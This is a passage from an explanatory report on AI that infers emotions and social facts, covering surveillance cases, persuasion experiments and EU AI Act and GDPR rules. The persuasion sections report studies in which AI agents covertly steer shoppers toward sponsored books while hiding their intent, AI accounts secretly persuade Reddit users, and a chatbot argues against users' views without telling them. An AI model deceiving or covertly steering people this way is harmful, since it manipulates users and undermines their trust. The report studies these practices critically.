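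Travellers have even less choice in a border interview. iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that ended in 2019, used an animated border guard to question travellers through a webcam while software looked for signs of lying in their faces. It ran pilots with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. In the developers' early laboratory test on about 30 people, the software was around 75% accurate. When a reporter for The Intercept tried the system and answered truthfully, it judged four of her 16 answers to be false.

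One reporter's experience proves little, but most of the people flagged by such a system would probably be honest, because liars are likely to be rare at a border. If one traveller in 1,000 were lying, a system that correctly classified 75% of liars and 75% of honest travellers would flag about 250 people in every 1,000, at most one of whom would be lying. Guards would have to either question a quarter of all travellers or ignore the flags.

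### Cameras at British railway stations

The trials at British stations are among the better-documented cases because a freedom of information request made the operator's own papers public. *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, lists eight stations that had connected AI software to their security cameras over the previous two years, including Euston and Waterloo in London and Manchester Piccadilly.

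The software's tasks included detecting trespassers, overcrowding, bicycle theft and slippery floors. At the ticket barriers, according to TechSpot, passengers who crossed a "virtual tripwire" triggered a camera, which sent their image to Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service. Rekognition can estimate age and gender and can label a face as happy, sad or angry. The Press and Journal reported that Network Rail, the public body that owns and runs Britain's main railway infrastructure, had written that the data could help it "measure satisfaction" and "maximise advertising and retail revenue".

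Big Brother Watch says some of the cameras analysed people's emotions, but a spokesperson quoted in The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions* says no such analysis took place. The spokesperson confirms that the system sent images to Amazon to record age and gender, but says this part of the programme has ended. According to Xataka On's *Officials Used AI Cameras to 'Read' Emotions on UK Subways*, Purple Transform, the consultancy that ran the trials, says it ruled out emotion detection and stored no images.

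The documents alone don't show which of the 50 possible uses listed in one spreadsheet the operator tested. Both sides accept that Network Rail photographed passengers at the barriers, had a company estimate their age and gender, and considered using the results to sell advertising. People who needed a train had no practical way to refuse.

Even a working emotion detector would have been poor evidence of satisfaction. A passenger may frown at the barrier because of a heavy suitcase or a late train, and the footage would not show why. Safety alerts are easier to justify because staff can look at the platform and see whether someone has fallen, though some alerts still require a judgment about intent. The Week's *How AI is used in UK train stations* describes another trial, at Willesden Green in London, where software checked for up to 77 things, from discarded newspapers to aggressive behaviour,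 which is much easier to get wrong.

### Monitoring at work

In early 2026, Burger King announced Patty, an AI chatbot in workers' headsets that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes it along with older forms of monitoring, such as counting keystrokes and analysing the tone and pitch of conversations with customers. Patty mostly detects words, and a manager who treats the count as a measure of friendliness is making the inference. Software that analyses the tone of a call infers more, and may assess the customer too.

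Sellers and the trade press make bigger claims. Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) states that AI can now read emotion and intent in workplace chat. It also quotes an executive at Qualtrics, which sells employee survey software, who argues that secrecy turns listening into monitoring. Being open with employees does not make the readings more accurate, and someone who writes "fine" may be content, busy or furious.

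The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that patent records show Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are interested in workers' emotions. A patent is evidence that a company wants to protect an idea, but not that the idea works or that anyone has installed it.

InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, cites an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that about 60% of large companies use monitoring software. The estimate includes programs that log keystrokes, screens and location, so it is weak evidence of how many employers try to read faces or voices. The same article cites a Pew survey in which about 70% of respondents opposed emotion recognition at work. California has since moved to bar such tools (Santiago, 2026, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*).

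Detecting tiredness is a more promising use. Some trucks have cameras that look for signs of fatigue in the driver's face, and an Australian mining company reported that headbands tracking brainwaves helped to cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero. The company may also have taken other safety measures, so its result doesn't show how much the headbands contributed. Still, fatigue shows in the body, the worker benefits from a correct alarm, and the company can count accidents afterwards, while there is no comparable way to check a score for enthusiasm.

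Monitoring can also change working conditions without inferring what workers think or feel. Three current or former Amazon delivery drivers in Colorado sued the company in 2023, claiming that AI-assisted surveillance and delivery quotas made it hard to take necessary breaks. Their complaint does not depend on the measurements being wrong. Amazon asked for arbitration and noted that the drivers work for outside contractors. The case was ongoing in 2026.

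### Glasses that film bystanders

Camera glasses give private individuals the same abilities. In June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta's app for its smart glasses contained unreleased code for a face-recognition feature known internally as NameTag. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) notes that core components had been in the app since January but the feature did not appear to be switched on. Meta said it was still only exploring the technology.

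The code was on 50 million phones, and Meta removed it a day after WIRED discovered it, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Miller, 2026) also reports the removal. There is no sign that the feature ever named a stranger for an ordinary wearer. Still, the episode shows that Meta could turn its glasses into a system that combines lookup with inference by delivering the missing part in an app update.

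Researchers have built glasses that interpret the person the wearer is talking to. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a system on RayNEO X2 glasses that combines the conversation and the partner's nonverbal cues with a stored profile linked to the partner's identity, then displays suggested replies. The live study showed that the device can run, but it did not show that the system interprets people correctly or measure whether conversations went better with it than without it.

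*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 232 current or potential wearers and 293 bystanders in China about six situations, which varied in setting and in whether the two people knew each other. Bystanders wanted more control over their data, and to be asked first more often, than wearers were willing to accept. The usual signal to bystanders is a small light on the frame, but it is hard to see in bright surroundings, and people who don't know the product won't understand it. Horne also mentions hobbyists who disable the light.

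Wang and colleagues also had 20 people, a mix of researchers and experienced users, assess twelve protective measures. Each measure had a drawback. A signal strong enough for bystanders to notice interrupts the conversation, while a badge or gesture that means "don't film me" relies on the person being filmed to use it. Automatic blurring requires no effort from bystanders, but it takes control away from the wearer and would remove the expressions that blind users most want described.

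### How people behave when they know they are being read

In Wang and colleagues' survey, between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would take some defensive action in sensitive settings, though many might do nothing in the moment. There is more evidence on how people actually respond to monitoring at work, but most of it concerns monitoring of activity rather than emotions.

In 2022, management researcher Daniel Ravid combined studies of more than 23,000 people and found no relation between monitoring and performance, though employers often expect people to work harder when watched. Monitoring also tended to increase stress. Psychologist Cornelius König, who reviewed the research in 2025, thinks that people may improve briefly and then return to their usual routines. He cites growing evidence that even police body cameras make no significant long-term difference to how officers or the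 public behave.

People also adjust to whatever the system measures. Some workers tap a key now and then while reading a book at lunch. A 2020 study found that electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their legal driving hours but more likely to crash, perhaps because they hurried to finish in time. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), based on ten interviews and nine online forums about work, found workers who said surveillance made them less productive and created distrust. People who post about surveillance are probably unhappier with it than most, so the study is better evidence of which harms occur than of how common they are.

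Workers respond to how employers explain monitoring policies as well as to the monitoring itself. In a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelance platform Upwork, top performers' productivity fell by nearly 20% when they were allowed to turn off the monitoring software without being told why. It did not fall when they were told this was a reward for good work. Ravid likewise found that people who understood how an employer monitored them and used the data felt more fairly treated and more satisfied. According to People Matters, a trade publication, the US Government Accountability Office acknowledged some safety and health benefits of monitoring but warned that constant observation can raise stress and push people to work at unsafe speeds.

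The psychologist Tara Behrend warns that constant observation can increase anxiety and burnout, and workers monitored by systems that read faces may start to manage their expressions to look right to the software. Sales and service staff already do this for customers, but a camera would extend it to the time between customers.

Such self-control would also make the systems' inferences less accurate. The pairs in FriendBench had no reason to hide whether they knew each other, and the teachers in Ambady and Rosenthal's clips were not performing for a machine. Once people know that relaxed laughter or still hands earn a better score, those cues will become less reliable evidence. A system could pass a test on ordinary recordings and become less accurate after an employer installs it. Few users would notice, since they rarely have a record to check it against.

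### Which cases become public

Documented cases are a poor guide to how common these uses are. The station trials became public because Network Rail, unlike a private shopping centre in Britain, has to answer freedom of information requests. WIRED could find NameTag because the code was in an app that anyone can download. Outsiders could have found much less if Meta had done all the processing on its own servers. The documented cases therefore probably overrepresent public bodies and consumer apps relative to employers' private systems.

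Many outcomes also go unreported. A company that drops a useless tool has little reason to announce it, and HireVue did so only after a public complaint. A hospital that uses a monitoring system successfully may never publish its results. Sellers publicise their successes, while campaign groups look for abuses, so neither set of examples can give a failure rate. Estimating one would require a list of installed systems drawn up before anyone knew how they had performed, along with the decisions each system influenced and what later happened to the people judged.

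## Does knowing about a person make a machine more persuasive?

In most of the systems described so far, the inference goes to someone other than the person judged, such as a manager or a border guard. A chatbot could instead use the inference to persuade the person it is talking to. For this to make the chatbot more persuasive, it must infer a fact about the person, adapt its message to that fact, and persuade them better than it would with a generic message. If any of these steps fails, the inference adds nothing, even if the chatbot is persuasive for other reasons.

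Most persuasion experiments give the model facts that participants reported in a survey instead of having it infer them. They therefore show what tailoring could achieve if the model's inferences were always right, but models often infer facts such as income incorrectly.

### Debates with and without personal details

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in 600 online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with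 the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

Compared with debates between two people without personal details, debating GPT-4 with those details raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). GPT-4 without the details raised the odds by 21.9%, and human opponents with them lowered the odds by 15.7%, but neither result was distinguishable from no effect.

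These figures mix the effect of the details with the effect of facing GPT-4. In a direct comparison of the two versions of GPT-4, the odds were 48.7% higher with the details, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. This means the version with the details would be more persuasive in about 60% of the cases where the two differ, with an interval from 49% to 69%. The original paper called the difference statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that to a calculation error and changed the P value from 0.04 to 0.07. They now advise caution about crediting the advantage to personalisation alone. With 150 debates in each condition, the experiment was too small to settle the question.

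The debates are also weak evidence on whether the model adapted its messages at all. GPT-4's writing was similar in length, tone and analytical style whether or not it had the personal details. It may still have chosen different arguments, which these measures would miss.

### Larger studies, smaller gains

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest gave the model the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. Another trained models on earlier conversations along with this information and nine background facts, such as age and party. The last used the same information to train a separate model, which picked the most persuasive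 of several possible replies.

Together, these methods added 0.43 percentage points of opinion change (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than one point. The average condition in the study moved opinions by 9.4 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive, about five times the gain from personalisation. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more opinion change, so the gain from personalisation was roughly equal to the change associated with one or two more claims.

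Smaller studies have found mixed results. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) report that in their earlier experiment, political messages tailored to people's demographic attributes were no more persuasive than untailored ones. They used one model and one way of prompting it, and they think the result may be a lower bound. Argyle et al. (2025) found that both customised and interactive AI messages changed attitudes, but *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes the gain from customising over a well-written general message as modest.

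*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Appeals tailored to the recipient raised more money than general ones in only one of the studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong traits did worse than general ones in both, so a system that has to guess the traits could do worse by tailoring its appeals than by not tailoring them.

### Why the results differ

The amount of information does not explain the gap between the debates and the larger study. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 six demographic facts, while Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models the person's own reasons for an opinion, which are more useful. Psychological traits might work better than either. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* summarises extensive research in which people find messages matched to their personality, motives or identity more relevant and change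 their attitudes more in response.

The strength of the message without personal details probably matters more. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, and without personal details it did not clearly beat an ordinary person, which left plenty of room for improvement. The models in the 2025 study could exchange up to ten turns with a participant and fill them with evidence, so they were already persuasive without personal details.

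Participants also revealed different amounts about themselves. Debaters argued a side chosen at random, so a model could learn little about their beliefs from their arguments. In the 2025 study, participants gave their own views, so even a model given no facts about them could answer their actual objections. A model can therefore learn from a conversation much of what it would learn from a profile.

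The effect of tailoring can also depend on the topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an experiment by Tappin and colleagues on two policies. Messages about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, shifted opinions whether or not they were matched to the person, while messages about an immigration policy clearly shifted opinions only when they were matched. An average over 707 issues could therefore hide a few where tailoring matters a lot.

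Studies also measure different outcomes. According to the survey paper *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people rated political adverts as slightly more persuasive when they were tailored to personality. People can find an argument good without changing their minds, so these ratings are weaker evidence of persuasion than a change in opinion or a donation.

### When the model has to find out for itself

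An experiment on the discussion site Reddit tested how persuasive replies were when tailored to facts a model had inferred about people, although the model worked from text alone. *Can AI Change Your View* (2025) describes how researchers ran AI accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. For some posts, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Other models drafted replies using that profile, and another picked the one to post. The models also wrote general replies, for which they saw only the post.

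Tailored replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, general ones 16.8%, and human replies 2.7%. The analysis covered 478 posts in three conditions. If these were about equal in size, the 95% interval around the 1.2-point gap between tailored and general replies runs from roughly −7 to +9.5 points. The researchers don't report how often the inferred profiles were correct, so a weak result could come from bad guesses about people or from tailoring that doesn't help even when the guesses are right.

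The forum's members had not agreed to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but that the lead researcher received a warning. The researchers later abandoned the study, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

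Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, used signals from the body instead. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size, and each had four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the readings and an instruction to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and in the other two it received neither. Participants learned about the sensing only after their second conversation.

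While the sensing was hidden, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the readings and 2.33 without them. Over all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 cases with the readings and 12 of 46 without. Once participants knew about the sensing, the gap in ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could be because they knew or because these conversations came later in the session.

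A preliminary test is good evidence that a model can adapt to such data. Four judges compared replies written with and without the readings and the instruction. They saw adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of judgments when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instruction, and 2.8% when it had only the readings.

The main experiment does not show that the adaptation suited the person, because the chatbot always received the readings and the instruction together. It also asked fewer questions when it had them, with question marks in 68% of its replies compared with 92% otherwise. A more assertive style might have impressed people even if every guess about their state was wrong. Giving the chatbot another participant's readings with the same instruction would have tested this.

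| Study | What the model knew | Where the facts came from | Result with the facts, compared with the version without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, debates | Six demographic facts | Survey | Odds of greater agreement 49% higher (−3% to +128%) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinion, reasons and up to nine background facts | Survey | Opinions moved 0.43 points more (0.22 to 0.64) |
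| *Can AI Change Your View* | Five traits | Inferred from past posts | 18.0% of replies succeeded, against 16.8% |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Sensors | Rated 1.42 points higher out of 7 (0.66 to 2.17) while hidden |

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have had a model infer facts from someone's face, voice or behaviour and then tested whether messages based on those facts persuade better. Such an experiment could have people talk by video to one model, with the same instruction to suit its arguments to the person, and randomly vary what the model receives:

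- no personal facts
- facts that the participant reported privately beforehand
- facts that the model inferred from the video
- facts that a different participant reported

Comparing reported facts with no facts would measure how much tailoring adds to persuasion when the information is right. Comparing inferred facts with no facts would test inference and tailoring together, and checking the inferences against the reported facts would show which were wrong. The group with someone else's facts would show what happens when the model confidently tailors its message to the wrong person.

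The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that opinions after the conversation have a standard deviation of about 15 points on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for people's initial opinions. Detecting a two-point gain with 80% probability would take about 900 people in each group. Detecting a gain of 0.43 points, as in the 2025 study, would take about 19,000 in each group.

The gain from inferred facts should usually be smaller than the gain from reported ones, because wrong guesses can make a message less persuasive. If a model guesses correctly with probability p, and a correct guess adds G while a wrong one subtracts L, the expected gain is pG − (1 − p)L. Kosinski's program inferred political views from controlled photographs with the equivalent of 61% accuracy. If G and L were equal, a persuader relying on such guesses would keep 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22 of the gain from perfect information.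 A model that tailored its message only when it was confident could keep more, if its confidence was justified.

### Persuasion that needs no profile

Models are already very persuasive without personal facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On British policy questions, the models moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

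The researchers do not report giving the models any personal facts, and they instructed the models to persuade with information. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human message length and typing speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. This is some evidence that understanding the listener is not the main route to persuasion, at least between strangers typing to each other.

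Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 people a custom-built chatbot to use for their own purposes. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the topic was relevant. Over eight weeks, this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

The assistant chose which side to argue based on the opinion each person had reported, and picked a side at random for people who were neutral. Participants who already used AI could also bring a summary of their preferences from another chatbot, but every group had this option, so the experiment does not test its effect. The assistant mentioned the policy in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered it. Better inference would not necessarily remove this obstacle to persuasion.

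Participants who gave the assistant more openings to raise the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations but did not change their minds more, probably because the brief mentions were too weak. People in the stealth group were also slightly more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A profile might help a company choose whom to approach, but the company would still need a conversation long enough to change someone's mind.

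### Steering without changing anyone's opinion

Someone who is tired, lonely or eager to buy can make a poor decision without changing any opinion. A company that detected such a state could time an offer to coincide with it. The EU's ban on manipulative AI systems likewise targets distorted behaviour rather than changed opinions.

Shopping experiments show that AI can steer choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI agent, after randomly designating a fifth of the books as sponsored. People using the search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected if sponsorship made no difference. When an AI agent promoted the sponsored books, people chose one 61.2% of the time. Labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly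 reduce the effect, and when the agent was told to hide its intent, fewer than one person in ten detected the steering.

The sponsored books were selected at random, so which ones the agent promoted did not depend on the buyer. The experiment shows how strong steering can be without a profile, but it doesn't test whether knowing that a buyer is tired or lonely would make the steering stronger.

Spotting the right moment to sell can be profitable even with poor inference, because the seller loses little by making an offer to someone who isn't ready to buy. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 visitors to an online shop are ready to buy. A model flags 60% of them and 30% of everyone else, a d' of about 0.8, which is lower than that of the best video model in FriendBench. It would flag 300 ready buyers and 2,850 other people, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong. The same number of offers sent at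 random would reach only about 158 ready buyers.

Companies can also adapt a machine's voice and appearance as well as its words. *PAIR* (2026) describes an agent that infers a user's emotion during a conversation and adjusts its voice, the colour of the surroundings and the pulse of an animated character, for instance slowing the pulse to calm the person. Nineteen people completed a 14-day trial, which tested emotional support rather than persuasion. A company could use the same design to calm a hesitant customer.

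People may also behave differently towards a system that seems to know them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked models for advice every day for five days. Models that remembered earlier conversations or had facts about the user from a survey changed how people sought advice and shared information. If such a system led people to disclose more, there would be less need for it to infer anything from their faces or voices.

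A fair test of timing would have the system make some offers when it judged a person to be tired, lonely or eager, and others at random moments. Researchers could then compare purchases to see whether the inference helped the seller, and refunds and later regret to see whether it hurt the buyer.

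## What laws and company rules now forbid

In the European Union, a shop that times its offers for when a customer feels low must comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Act bans a short list of practices, imposes detailed duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses, and requires some systems to come with a notice to the people affected. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

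None of the bans mentions friendship, rank or marriage. Whether the Act covers a guess about such a fact depends mostly on how it defines emotion recognition and biometric data.

### Emotions, intentions and the body

Article 3 defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data. The definition includes intentions, although every example in the Act's explanatory text is a feeling, such as happiness or contempt. It does not cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a shop that detected only tiredness would not be using emotion recognition. Detecting loneliness would probably count.

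The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data from technical processing of someone's body or behaviour, including the face, voice, gait, heartbeat and typing rhythm. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, counts such data as biometric only if it can identify the person. The AI Act has no such condition, so it also covers a camera used to analyse expressions without identifying anyone.

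The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, cover many borderline cases. A broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile, because a smile is a visible expression, but concluding from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy is emotion recognition. Calling anger an "angry attitude" does not exempt a system. Inferring emotions from the way someone types counts as emotion recognition, while inferring them from written text does not. The ban therefore does not cover software, advertised by some sellers, that infers mood from workplace chat using only the words.

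The guidelines do not bind courts, but regulators will probably follow them.

### Work, school and the medical exception

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers chose these settings because workers and students have little power to refuse. The European Commission interprets the workplace ban as covering job applicants, the self-employed and video calls.

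Some of its examples turn on who is being judged:

- A call centre may not track its employees' anger by voice, but it may track its customers' anger, for instance to help staff cope.
- A supermarket may use cameras to spot customers who seem about to commit a robbery, if it keeps employees out of the analysis and has sufficient safeguards.
- A university may follow students' eyes during an online exam to detect cheating, but may not infer their anxiety or interest.
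- Emotion recognition in staff training is lawful if the results stay away from the personnel department and cannot affect the person's job.

The exception for medical and safety uses is narrow. The Commission limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and rejects general monitoring of stress, burnout or depression. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot cite it to justify emotion recognition aimed at catching thieves. The Commission does accept emotion recognition that helps employees or students with autism, or improves access for blind or deaf people. It does not make clear whether an ordinary phone app that describes colleagues' faces, but is not sold as a medical device, would qualify.

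### Sorting people by their bodies

Another ban covers systems that sort individuals by biometric data to guess their race, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The ban is limited to these traits, so it does not cover guessing age or gender from a face, or guessing whether someone is married, rich or well connected.

The Commission's guidelines exclude from the ban sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as a cross on a chain, but treat inferring religion from tattoos or faces as banned. A platform would break the law if it guessed users' sexual orientation from their photographs to target advertisements. Wang and Kosinski's classifier would be banned for this purpose even if it didn't work, because the ban also covers systems that only claim to make the inference. How much the classifier relied on grooming is unsettled, and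 this could matter in court because make-up is more like an accessory than a physical feature such as a jawbone.

The European Parliament and Council (2024) also explain in the Act's introductory paragraphs why they banned social scoring. The ban covers scores based on people's behaviour, or on known or inferred personal characteristics, that lead to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. It could apply to a lender that refused loans to people whom an office system had rated as unpopular.

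### Manipulation

The ban on manipulation applies when AI uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort someone's behaviour and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and may build up over time. The ban applies even if the company did not intend the harm. A separate ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable.

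The European Parliament and Council add that lawful advertising is not manipulation in itself. An agent that steered most buyers towards sponsored books while hiding its intent, as in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, would be deceptive, but the ban probably wouldn't cover it because an unwanted e-book is hardly a significant harm. Using the same technique to sell an expensive loan to somebody in debt would be much more likely to be prohibited. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, so a regulator would probably have to show that the system's technique was manipulative rather than rely on the customer's loneliness alone.

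### What changed in 2026

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an EU amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those in employment, education and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These duties include risk management and human oversight.

The Act classes emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk rather than banning it, so the postponement exempts most such systems from the Act's accuracy and oversight requirements for 16 months.

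The amendment also added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026. They concern sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), so they do not affect guesses about social facts.

Since 2 August 2026, as scheduled, anyone who deploys emotion recognition or biometric categorisation has had to tell the people exposed to it, with an exception for lawful systems that detect crime. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay in transparency rules covers only the marking of AI-generated content. The official code of practice on labelling such content does not cover the duty to notify, so companies have to rely on the Commission's guidelines of July 2026 (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

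The duty to notify people falls on "deployers", a term that under the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A shop with emotion-reading cameras therefore has to put up a notice, but a party guest wearing glasses that infer the other guests' emotions doesn't have to tell them.

### Three guesses about colleagues

An employer in the EU might want software that guesses which employees are friends, who holds the power in a meeting, and who is about to resign.

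| The system guesses that | From faces, voices or movements | From emails, calendars or chat text |
|---|---|---|
| Two colleagues are friends | Outside the bans unless it also infers feelings; a notice is probably necessary | Outside the bans; no notice under the AI Act |
| One person holds power in a meeting | Outside the bans unless it also infers feelings; a notice is probably necessary | Outside the bans; no notice under the AI Act |
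| Someone will resign | Banned, on the Commission's reading | Outside the bans; no notice under the AI Act |

**Friends.** Friendship is neither an emotion nor an intention, and it is not on the list of sensitive groups. But the evidence for it is often what people feel. Listeners in Bryant and colleagues' study judged friendship from how freely people laughed, and the Act names amusement as an emotion. Software that labelled each laugh as amused and then counted the labels would infer an emotion to reach its answer. A model trained only to answer "friends" or "strangers" has no such labelling step, though it may do something similar internally. It would probably be lawful, because the definition depends on a system's purpose.

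The system may still count as biometric categorisation, because it uses people's voices or movements to assign them to a category. If so, the employer must notify employees, even though the category is harmless. The closest official example is in *Biometrics*, a European Commission page of cases for companies. It describes airport cameras that sort passengers into profiles such as solo travellers and families, and classes the system as high-risk because the sorting begins with characteristics such as ethnic origin. Without that step, the family label would not make the airport system high-risk under the rules on biometrics.

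**Power.** Guessing someone's rank is lawful on the same reasoning, because rank is a position rather than an emotion. But a product that reports on meetings could easily break the ban. It could report who spoke longest, which is a measurement, or who seemed to be in charge, which is a judgment about status, but "Ben seemed intimidated" is an inference about an emotion. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat monitoring the emotional tone of a team's video calls as banned, even when the aim is to prevent conflict. The ban also covers use, so a manager who uploads a recording to a general-purpose chatbot and asks who looked unhappy breaks it too.

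**Resignation.** A plan to resign is an intention. The workplace ban mentions only emotions, but the definition in Article 3 also covers intentions, and the European Commission argues that the ban should be read to match it. An employer could reply that lawmakers used the word "intentions" in the definition and left it out of the ban. But the ban doesn't mention biometric data either, and it is limited to such data only by the same argument for consistency. An employer who relied on the literal text would therefore have to accept that the ban also covers inferring emotions from emails.

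These rules do not cover predicting resignations from email habits or calendar entries, because those are not biometric data. This is strange, since such records may well reveal more about someone's plans than a face does.

All three systems could count as high-risk from December 2027 if the employer uses them to manage people. The Act lists as high-risk AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour or affects promotion and dismissal. The European Commission's example page *Employment* describes a law firm that scores associates on their billing, response to emails and participation in voluntary activities, and assigns work by the score. Using a resignation score to decide who receives an important project would be similar. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the test is whether the output materially influences the decision, even if a manager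 formally makes it.

Companies can sometimes keep a system out of the high-risk category by showing that it does only preparatory work. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) rule this out for any system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, interests or likely behaviour. A resignation score for a named employee is profiling, but a forecast of how many people in a large firm will leave next year, with no individual scores, probably is not.

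People who work through digital platforms, such as couriers, have broader protection under a separate EU directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. It forbids platforms to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, whatever the source, or to predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights such as the right to join a union.

### When a guess becomes sensitive data

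A system outside the AI Act's bans can still be unlawful under the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes. The GDPR covers inferred facts as well as collected ones. In a 2017 ruling on exam scripts, the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, so an opinion about somebody can be their personal data. An employer who stores a guess that two people are friends therefore needs a legal basis, and must inform them and give them access if they ask. Employees' consent is usually a weak basis because they can't freely refuse.

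The rules are much stricter for special categories of data, which include health, religion and sexual orientation. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, including the name of their spouse or partner, on a public website. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but the Court reasoned that a reader can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it, and that the protection would fail if it covered only explicit statements of the sensitive fact. Publishing the name therefore counted as processing sensitive data.

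By this reasoning, a system that labels two identifiable people as a couple processes data on their sexual orientation, whatever their sexes, so the company needs explicit consent or one of a few other justifications. Labels such as "friends" or "colleagues" normally don't trigger this requirement. The requirement may apply even when the model is wrong, because the Court held in a 2023 case about Meta that the restriction applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

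The AI Act is narrower than the GDPR here. Its ban on sorting people by sexual orientation covers only systems whose objective is to infer it, so a program that labels couples in holiday photographs could fall outside the ban but still be subject to the GDPR.

The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but the Court has read this exemption narrowly too. In 2014 it ruled that the exemption did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the public street. Someone who records strangers with camera glasses might lose the exemption for the same reason, even though the AI Act would not treat them as a deployer.

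### American states and Britain

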